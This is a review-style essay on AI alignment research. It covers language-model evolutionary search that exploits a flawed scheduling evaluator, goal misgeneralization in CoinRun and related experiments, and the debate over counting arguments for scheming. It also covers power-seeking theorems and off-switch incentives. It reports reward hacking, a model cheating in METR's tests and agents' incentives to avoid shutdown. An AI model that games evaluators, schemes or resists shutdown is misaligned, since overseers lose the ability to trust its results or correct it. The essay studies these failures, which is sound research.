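*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to holding everything but the search method fixed. It compares three evolutionary strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, in which a language model writes the candidate programs. All three used GPT-5-mini with the same objective and evaluator, and each had forty runs of 200 rounds.

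One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, in three batches of 100, so that they finished as soon as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that every transaction appeared, so a program could shorten the schedule by leaving some out.

| Strategy | Best score in forty runs | Transactions scheduled by that program |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
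| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

All the strategies could have exploited the flaw, but their best programs differed in whether they did and to what extent. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction in each batch and skipped the other 99. Only two of its forty runs produced a program that did this. If both scored about 21,000, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, below the average for either rival strategy.

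Two extreme runs are too few to show that AdaEvolve is especially prone to extreme exploits. If they had fallen at random among the eighty runs of AdaEvolve and EvoX, both would be AdaEvolve's about a quarter of the time. But more runs make an extreme exploit more likely to appear. The chance of getting at least one of the two extreme runs would have been 5% with a single run of AdaEvolve and 44% with ten. Oved and colleagues point out that studies in this field usually report between one and three runs, which would seldom reveal such a flaw.

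### More capable agents

An optimizer can also change by becoming more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the paper used handwritten flawed rewards in several environments, and most of these rewards led to reward hacking. In some settings, Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes in behaviour, which they call phase transitions, once agents passed some level of capability.

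Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher G and gained less from optimization, but G peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between M and G was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to rule out an abrupt change at some larger size. Gao and colleagues also say their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn against extrapolating to models that are.

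In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, larger models were less prone to decline. But a model trained with DPO is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger one may score answers more accurately as well as optimize harder. A model can be "more capable" because it searches harder, starts from a better point or has a more accurate measure, and these may affect G differently.

### The missing comparison

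A gap between M and G appeared under best-of-n, reinforcement learning, direct preference tuning, value iteration and evolutionary search, though not in every run. This supports the claim that the gap doesn't depend on one optimization method. The method did affect how much change it took for G to peak, how high it peaked, and how fully the search exploited a flaw. In the digit task, the method should also determine whether half the answers are correct or almost none.

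Most of these experiments use neural networks, either to produce the candidates or to score them. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments do not, but their two rules for applying pressure use the same calculation, so comparing them barely tests a change of optimizer. Oved and colleagues changed only how the search selects programs, and a single language model wrote all the programs.

None of these experiments gives one fixed, flawed measure to systems built in fundamentally different ways. An experiment that did might compare a trained neural network, a population of programs that changes by random mutation, and a planner with hand-written rules, all on one task with a true goal that researchers can score separately. It would need many runs of each, because a search may find a flaw only occasionally. It should also compare the systems at equal M rather than equal KL divergence. KL divergence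 was misleading even when comparing two methods applied to the same language model, and a planner may have no starting distribution to measure it from.

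## Learned goals that fit the training data and fail elsewhere

Most of the failures described so far began with a measure that differed from the true goal. A learner can also fail when the measure is exactly right, because it is scored only on the situations in its training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralization to this limit and adds that one system can have both problems.

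Suppose a system has learned the right choice in every training situation and then meets ten new situations, each with two options. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to make those ten choices, so 1,024 rules fit the training data equally well. Even a perfect reward doesn't help choose among them, because they all earn the same reward in training.

*No-free-lunch theorems* generalize this example. Across all 1,024 possible answer keys, each of a learner's ten predictions is right half the time, so every learner averages five out of ten. A learner can do better only if some keys are more likely than others and its inductive bias favours the likely ones. Learning often works because real tasks do make some keys more likely, but no learner can generalize well in every possible world.

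Most of the 1,024 rules would produce behaviour that looks random. Goal misgeneralization is a narrower failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it in *Goal Misgeneralization* as a case where the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The system doesn't have to represent that other goal internally or want it.

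One of their examples is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a bot that already knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order, it skilfully followed the bot and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could see the penalties.

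### Which error is responsible

Maier and colleagues attribute misgeneralization mainly to estimation error, the term in their equation for error from finite data, rather than to optimization error (from the search) or approximation error (from the design). Scoring a model on a sample of situations changes the objective itself, while imperfect search and a limited design make an objective harder to reach.

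The equation assumes that a single model fits the training data best, but sometimes several rules fit it perfectly. The type of error then depends on which rule we treat as the best fit. The whole failure is estimation error if we choose the rule that training produced, and optimization error if we choose the intended rule. The first choice makes more sense, because a stronger search on the same data could not improve the fit.

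Inferring a goal from someone's behaviour has a similar problem. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no choices, but two reward functions can also agree on every choice observed so far and disagree about later ones. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights by finding weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that explain Alice's choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. On both trips in the data, she took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices just as well, but an assistant with these weights would pick expensive night flights whenever several non-stop flights were available.

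The flight assistant does not need a neural network, so the example shows that the problem can occur without deep learning. Because Shah and colleagues made the example up, it gives no evidence of how often that would happen.

### CoinRun and other early experiments

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 generated levels. The network received a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

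The training levels varied widely, but the coin's position never changed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin, and more randomization helped further. Because an agent that runs to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, they compared these results with those of an agent that can't see the coin.

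Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and found the same failure. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. Placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels.

The same kind of variation was less effective in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner. They gradually enlarged the region around that corner where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed therefore depends on the task, even for similar networks.

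In another game, the agent had to collect keys and earned a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had plenty of chests but few keys, so collecting keys was a good guide to reward. When a test level had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to adopt goals that are simpler than the intended one, or that offer more frequent signs of progress.

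It can be hard to name a single goal that such a system has learned. The CoinRun network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training.

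A different learner can also learn a different goal from the same rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, describes an agent that trained on levels with the coin at the right, then continued learning on the test levels without rewards, and learned to go for the coin. This shows that an agent can resolve the ambiguity without new rewards, but it isn't a clean comparison of inductive biases, because the extra levels gave this agent information the original one lacked.

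Shah and colleagues found a similar failure without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown numbers. In each example, the computer asked for the unknowns before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" It had followed the rule of asking at least one question before answering, which fit all ten examples.

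We can't infer how common the problem is from these early experiments, because researchers designed many of them to produce it. The problem is also harder to identify in a commercial model. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a shop. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so "be informative" fit the data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, and they may have preferred such answers. In that case, the reward itself was wrong. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to know what the training rewarded.

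### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work shows how a learner's starting point can affect which rule it learns when the training data fits more than one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) took a language model with one billion parameters and trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" correctly answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The model took each role about half the time.

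Barzdukas and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The model had learned to answer as Alice, and it had not lost the ability to answer correctly, since the questions were identical under both labels. They saw the same pattern in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and also when they replaced the labels with two different sets of questions.

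The researchers also analyse a simplified model that follows rule i with probability wᵢ. Let rᵢ be the average reward of that rule in training, and R the average over all the rules. Each probability is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable score, which training changes at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R).

Any rule that earns less reward than the best eventually disappears. If two rules are tied for best, the one with the higher starting probability pulls further ahead, even though both earn the same reward. For example, suppose two rules earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, while a third earns nothing and starts at 50%. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the other two are at about 82% and 17%.

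Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters into the model, and they don't expect natural failures to resemble their examples closely. Their results show what reinforcement learning does with rules a model already contains. In an ordinary language model, such starting tendencies might come from characters it learned from text, but we can't learn from this experiment which tendencies those are or how strong they are.

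In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training history shapes goals in much smaller networks. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in a maze, such as a red cross, with one goal object or two in succession. Each agent then chose between the objects in 276 pairs. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so their preferences could have been far less consistent.

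Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. If the old and new goal objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agent became more attracted to that feature and learned less about the new object's other feature, so the order of training mattered. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences from its training history using a model with only a few hidden variables, including for kinds of training they had not used to fit the model.

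Their agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams used convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, and the same reinforcement learning algorithm. So knowing the general type of learner is evidently not enough to predict which goal it will adopt.

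Other work tries to choose better training levels. *Regret* is the difference between the highest reward an agent could have earned in a level and the reward it did earn. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret, so a search for high-regret levels should find those where the coin has moved. Choosing levels with low rewards instead can fail, because some levels offer little reward even to a perfect agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training on high-regret levels helps, but the method still needs a generator that can produce them and a reward that is correct in them.

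### Learned optimizers and the evolution analogy

A system can misgeneralize without doing any internal search, so it need not be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Langosco and colleagues did not show that their CoinRun agent searched this way. A learned optimizer might be more dangerous, because it could search for new ways to pursue the wrong objective.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) question whether an internal objective would work that way. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough proposals, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They argue that it would be exploiting the classifier's mistakes, not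 inventing clever schemes to avoid lawsuits. This is the Goodhart effect inside a single system, and the outcome again depends on which plans are available. A hospital that never operates would still be a serious failure, so the example bears more on what an internal search would do than on whether it would be safe.

Hubinger and colleagues used an analogy with evolution to illustrate learned optimizers. Langosco and colleagues extend it to goal misgeneralization, observing that people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Many organisms have too little experience or computing power to pursue a distant goal directly, and may get closer to it by pursuing simpler goals that usually lead to it.

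Others use evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow much faster than training alone could improve them. Pope (2023) rejects this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of it is lost when they die, and selection makes only small changes to their genes. Pope argues that humans advanced rapidly once they could pass on much more of what they learned. AI training doesn't lose learning in a comparable way, because it directly changes the network that will act.

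*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one episode in human history isn't a good reason to stop citing evolution altogether, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to argue that AIs will have alien preferences, they give an extended metaphor without clear premises or a theory that data could refute.

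The evolution analogy supports the claim that selection for one thing can produce planners that pursue another, even if evolution doesn't closely resemble gradient descent. It is weak evidence about which goals an AI will learn, or how often they will be wrong. Humans are a single case, and nobody was checking their goals during evolution and adding corrective examples like the 2% of levels that helped in CoinRun. People today also form their desires in the modern world, so they are not quite like an agent that trained in one environment and then moved to another. CoinRun is better evidence that such a mismatch can occur, since we know both the reward and the training data.

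### The dispute over counting

Some writers go further and argue that training is likely to produce a wrong goal because there are so many possible wrong goals. Belrose and Pope mainly criticize a version of this argument by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. It concerns *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power. In his version, almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well in training if that would help it later, while an AI that behaves well without such a plan needs a more specific goal. Possible schemers therefore outnumber the other possible AIs that behave well in training, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

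Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The number of rules that fit those 992 sums has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those rules give wrong answers on other sums.

Networks can learn rules that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%, while ordinary training produced a similar network that scored 98.5%. Training evidently doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit. Belrose and Pope argue that assuming otherwise mistakenly relies on the *principle of indifference*, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we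 know no reason to favour any of them. The principle also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

Several commenters on the essay accept that a plain count is misleading but say the argument still holds if we weight each rule by the learner's inductive bias. One points out that a simple rule leaves more of a network's settings free, so more networks implement it. A weighted count can therefore predict that a network will learn addition. Another argues that bad rules would still have most of the weight under any reasonable account of that bias. A critic replies that the conclusion then depends on the weights, and nobody has shown that bad rules get more weight. The critic also cites CoinRun, where a few randomized levels led the agent to pursue the coin, although a vast number of strange rules would also have fit those levels.

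The ten new situations show how much depends on the weights. Suppose the right choice in every training situation was "left", and the new situations are ordered from most to least similar to the training data. Suppose also that the learner divides a rule's weight by 100 each time its answer switches along that order. "Always left" then has about 91% of the total weight, and a rule that switches to "right" halfway along has about 0.9%. The learner will probably be right if "always left" is the intended rule and almost certainly wrong if the switching rule is, although 1,024 rules fit the training data in both cases.

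The addition example is also less reassuring about goals than it may seem. The CoinRun agent did well on new levels as long as the coin stayed at the right, so an agent can perform well on new examples of a familiar kind and still have learned the wrong goal. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that training performance predicts test performance even when the test data look fairly different. But that is a trend across many tasks, and there can be exceptions when a feature that was constant in training changes.

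Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, based on the failure of the counting argument and what they regard as evidence about inductive bias. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't by itself justify such a low figure, so most of the support must come from the evidence about bias. They argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. Barzdukas and colleagues found that a one-letter label could determine whether a model answered or refused, and that this behaviour survived reinforcement learning. But they had introduced it deliberately, so their results don't show how often it would arise spontaneously.

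*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of these arguments as follows: there are many more Xs than Ys, so X is more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect Y. Theorems about power-seeking also rely on counting goals, and how much they predict depends on a similar condition. An inductive bias that suits the task can be a strong reason to expect the intended goal, but it has to be established for the particular learner and situation.

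Shah and colleagues consider a learner that keeps every rule consistent with its data and asks a person whenever the rules disagree. In each of the ten new situations, the 1,024 rules split evenly between the two options, so the learner would have to ask every time. To ask less often, it must discount some rules in advance, and it might discount the intended one. Any kind of learner can therefore misgeneralize if it acts on its own in situations that its data leave open. How often it does so, and which goal it then pursues, depend on its inductive bias and on what happened to vary in its training data.

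## Why different goals can favour the same means

Designers often can't tell which goal a system has learned, but they may still be able to predict some of its behaviour if most goals require the same means. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to survive, acquire resources, improve itself and stop people from changing its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of π and one whose goal is to make paperclips both have to keep running, and both would benefit from more computers.

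Bostrom's thesis is that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Neither claim depends on how the agent works.

### Counting goals in Pac-Man

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the thesis mathematically. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a value. Turner and colleagues work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

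*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. A ghost is close by on the player's left. The player dies if it goes left, but if it goes right, it survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible orders.

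| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two cases and survival in four, because two of the three endings require survival. The example does not treat life as valuable in itself, and a player whose reward function ranks death highest should still go left.

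The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate sets of outcomes. If the first set includes a relabelled copy of the second, then for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as the second. A permutation reassigns the same rewards among the states. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. Agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid that state because there are many others where they could settle instead.

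Whether different goals favour the same means depends partly on how much the agent cares about the long run. Suppose an agent cares only about the next state, and going left or right leads to one state each. If the rewards for both states come from the same distribution, either direction is equally likely to be better, however many options lie beyond.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as

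power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over reward functions.

V(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there has a power of n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 0.99 for 99.

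A state with more power in this sense is usually, but not always, the better choice for most reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can outweigh small losses under many. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going to the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

### Choosers that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli prove that they needn't be, as long as whatever makes the choice is retargetable. Let A be a set of outcomes, such as death, and B another set, such as the cherry and the apple. Let θ be the settings that determine the choice, such as the three values in a row of the table. A decision procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for any θ, there are n permutations that meet two conditions:

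- each of them turns every version of θ that favours A into an allowed version that favours B;
- no two of them ever produce the same version.

The proof works by counting. Suppose k versions of θ favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k versions that favour B, and no two permutations produce the same version, so at least n × k versions favour B. In the Pac-Man table, the top two rows favour death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry turns them into the middle two rows, and swapping the values of death and the apple turns them into the bottom two. Here n and k are both 2, so at least four rows favour survival.

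The next table applies the definition to four ways of choosing.

| How the player chooses | Rows that favour death | Rows that favour survival | Retargetable from death to survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most valuable ending | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Takes the least valuable ending | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Picks one of the three endings at random | 0 | 6 | Yes, trivially |
| "Stubborn": always dies | 6 | 0 | No |

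The random player survives two-thirds of the time whatever the values are, so it never needs retargeting. The stubborn player ignores the values, so permuting them doesn't change what it does.

The theorem is therefore very general, covering even a player that always gets what it values least and one that values nothing. This means that "seeking power" in the paper's title doesn't have to describe a motive, since a random draw usually lands in the larger set just because that set is larger.

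### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. Suppose the reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the starting room, because the player can end up in more rooms and with more combinations of items. If the screens possible after leaving outnumber those possible after staying by 50 to 1, then for every permutation of the rewards that makes staying best, at least 50 make leaving best.

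Real learning algorithms can't search through every possible screen. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could make it leave. In this game it resembled the stubborn player. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms and is rewarded for the items it holds at the end, with a different positive value for each kind. In the first room it can get only a key, while outside it can also get a sword. If it stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values will make it leave. The swap matters only for an agent that can't reliably collect both items, because one that could would leave whatever their values.

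Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm is one that people can direct at many tasks. If they are right, that is a reason to expect the tendency to grow with capability, whatever the learning method. They also wrote in 2022 that agents posed little danger of this kind because agents couldn't yet learn such complex sequences of actions. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that we can now rely on this limit much less.

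The result also depends on what is rewarded. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the reward is for the move itself, most permutations favour one of the other four moves, and the player dies, but if the reward is for where the player ends up, most permutations favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents rewarded for their moves less worrying but also less useful.

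### What the counts leave out

The theorems count settings without weighting them, but training produces some settings more often than others. If it produced each of the two rows that favour death 45% of the time, and each of the four that favour survival 2.5% of the time, the player would die 90% of the time even though most rows favour survival. Arguments that count the rules a network might learn face the same problem. Turner and colleagues acknowledge it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they also say that one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

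The count also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that this leaves two possibilities. If agents really would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would see that its states are much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to their behaviour, and we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

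The second possibility is more plausible. But an agent with goals in the outside world has more reason to distinguish between building a hospital and building a factory than between two counts of sheep. If we count only outcomes that the agent is likely to value differently, survival may still lead to more of them. Counting this way requires assuming something about what agents care about, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

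Power in these theorems also means having options, which is different from having power over people. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza together who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and none has less because the others have it too. One person's power comes at least partly at others' expense when people want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power takes it from someone else.

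### How strong the tendency is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Some people reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent AI. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the drawbacks are small without knowing the agent's desires.

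He then supposes that an agent's desires are random. Each possible outcome has a value independent of the others, and none is likely to have a higher value than another. In a one-off choice between two acts with different consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if the choice is between living and dying.

The Pac-Man count is consistent with this. Survival had the advantage there only because it let the player make a second choice, between the cherry and the apple. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which fruit a player who goes right gets. Survival is then worth the average of the two fruits. When death is worth 10, the average is 2.5 and death is better. When death is worth 0, the average is 7.5 and survival is better. When death is worth 5, the average is also 5 and they tie. Death is better in two rows, survival is better in two, and they tie in two.

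Gallow finds that a choice among three or more acts is biased towards those that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so it's less likely to be extremely good or bad. If the values of outcomes follow a normal distribution, the spread in an act's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. A guaranteed outcome has a relative spread of 1, a coin toss 0.71 and an even four-way gamble 0.5. An act with a larger spread is more likely to be either the best or the worst option. In Gallow's illustration, these three acts are chosen with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, respectively. This bias can work against survival, since a highly disruptive AI might leave less to chance by dying.

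Gallow finds two further biases when agents face a series of decisions, one towards keeping their desires and one towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement as such, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it still has.

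Survival usually brings more choices later, so Gallow's third bias would favour it in many real decisions. Even a modest bias may matter, since, as Tarsney points out, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Gallow's results are therefore a better objection to calling catastrophe the default outcome than to treating it as a serious risk.

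### Options that power cannot rank

Gallow also objects that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends with no downside, then it is useful in the same way that birthday candles with no downside are. Tarsney responds with definitions that don't mention the agent's ends. In his model, an agent's options are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about, and an agent with a wider range of options has more power.

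His strongest result concerns a gain that widens this range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will want such a gain, because it can then shift a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will also accept a small enough risk to get the gain. So his result covers what an agent would do to acquire power as well as whether having it would help.

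Real choices seldom widen an agent's options in every direction, because most of them close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two abilities:

- it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely;
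- it can triple the odds of any one outcome, which gives that outcome a probability of 25% and each of the others about 8%.

An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes and wants to avoid the tenth will prefer the first ability, because it rules out the bad outcome, while the second leaves about an 8% chance of it. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes will prefer the second ability, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Neither ability is better for every goal, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing its goal.

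Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or trying would mean sacrificing a great deal. He thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

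### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into three claims of increasing strength. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last is enough for the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence.

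An agent won't necessarily do everything that would help it get a useful resource, because it may have other goals that conflict with doing so. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its rivals, since it may also give some weight to the welfare of their people.

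A single reward function can give weight to money, fairness and other people's lives at once, so the mathematics doesn't need a new kind of agent to represent several goals. These examples challenge the assumption that such combinations are no more likely than any others. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so the two possibilities should cancel out. That is correct under complete ignorance, but people who build and train a system know something about it.

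Thorstad argues that we learn little about any actual agent by counting permutations of its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could commit many other crimes against her, and most permutations of his values would have him commit one of them. But adding to the list of possible crimes hardly changes the chance that he would have grown up to be a criminal. In the same way, he says, a reasonably well-trained AI that accepts shutdown does not have those values merely by luck.

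This is a strong objection to reading the count as a probability, but it is less reassuring about AI risk because it assumes that training gives AI systems roughly decent values. Agents in CoinRun and similar experiments learned the wrong goals, though Thorstad replies that those systems were very simple and that no known case is severe enough to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of how a model would act. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, even though it could presumably have explained why cheating was wrong.

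Thorstad also objects that even proving that agents will avoid shutdown wouldn't show that they will try to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown would help an agent that already had such a plan, but that doesn't make agents likely to have one. He's right about this, but an agent that resists shutdown for any reason is already a problem, because people rely on shutdown to correct mistakes of every kind.

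### When the incentive is absent or reversed

The theorems describe tendencies across many goals. For a particular objective, researchers can often work out whether the agent has any reason to interfere with its off switch. Tom Everitt and colleagues do this with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect the agent's decision, the things it affects and the agent's score. An agent that makes a single decision can have an instrumental incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the score.

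A robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee might have the path

robot's action → switch works or not → robot keeps running → coffee arrives → reward.

Designers can break this path at either end, by putting the switch where the robot can't affect it or by giving the same reward whether or not someone switches the robot off. The same method applies to a recommender system rewarded for clicks. The system may gain by changing users' opinions, since these affect what users click on. If the reward instead comes from a fixed model that predicts clicks from users' original opinions, no path to the reward runs through their later opinions, so the incentive disappears. The recommendations may still change users' opinions, but only as a side effect.

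A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. The diagram also represents the objective the designers wrote, so if training has produced an agent with a different goal, analysing that agent requires a separate diagram.

The incentive to avoid being switched off can even reverse, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with the *off-switch game*. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person, U. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Acting is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows U will stop the robot only when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0, which is at least as much as either alternative.

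Suppose U is +10 with 60% probability and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 6 because the person prevents the bad cases, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If the robot were certain that U was +10, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, so it would have no reason to prefer waiting.

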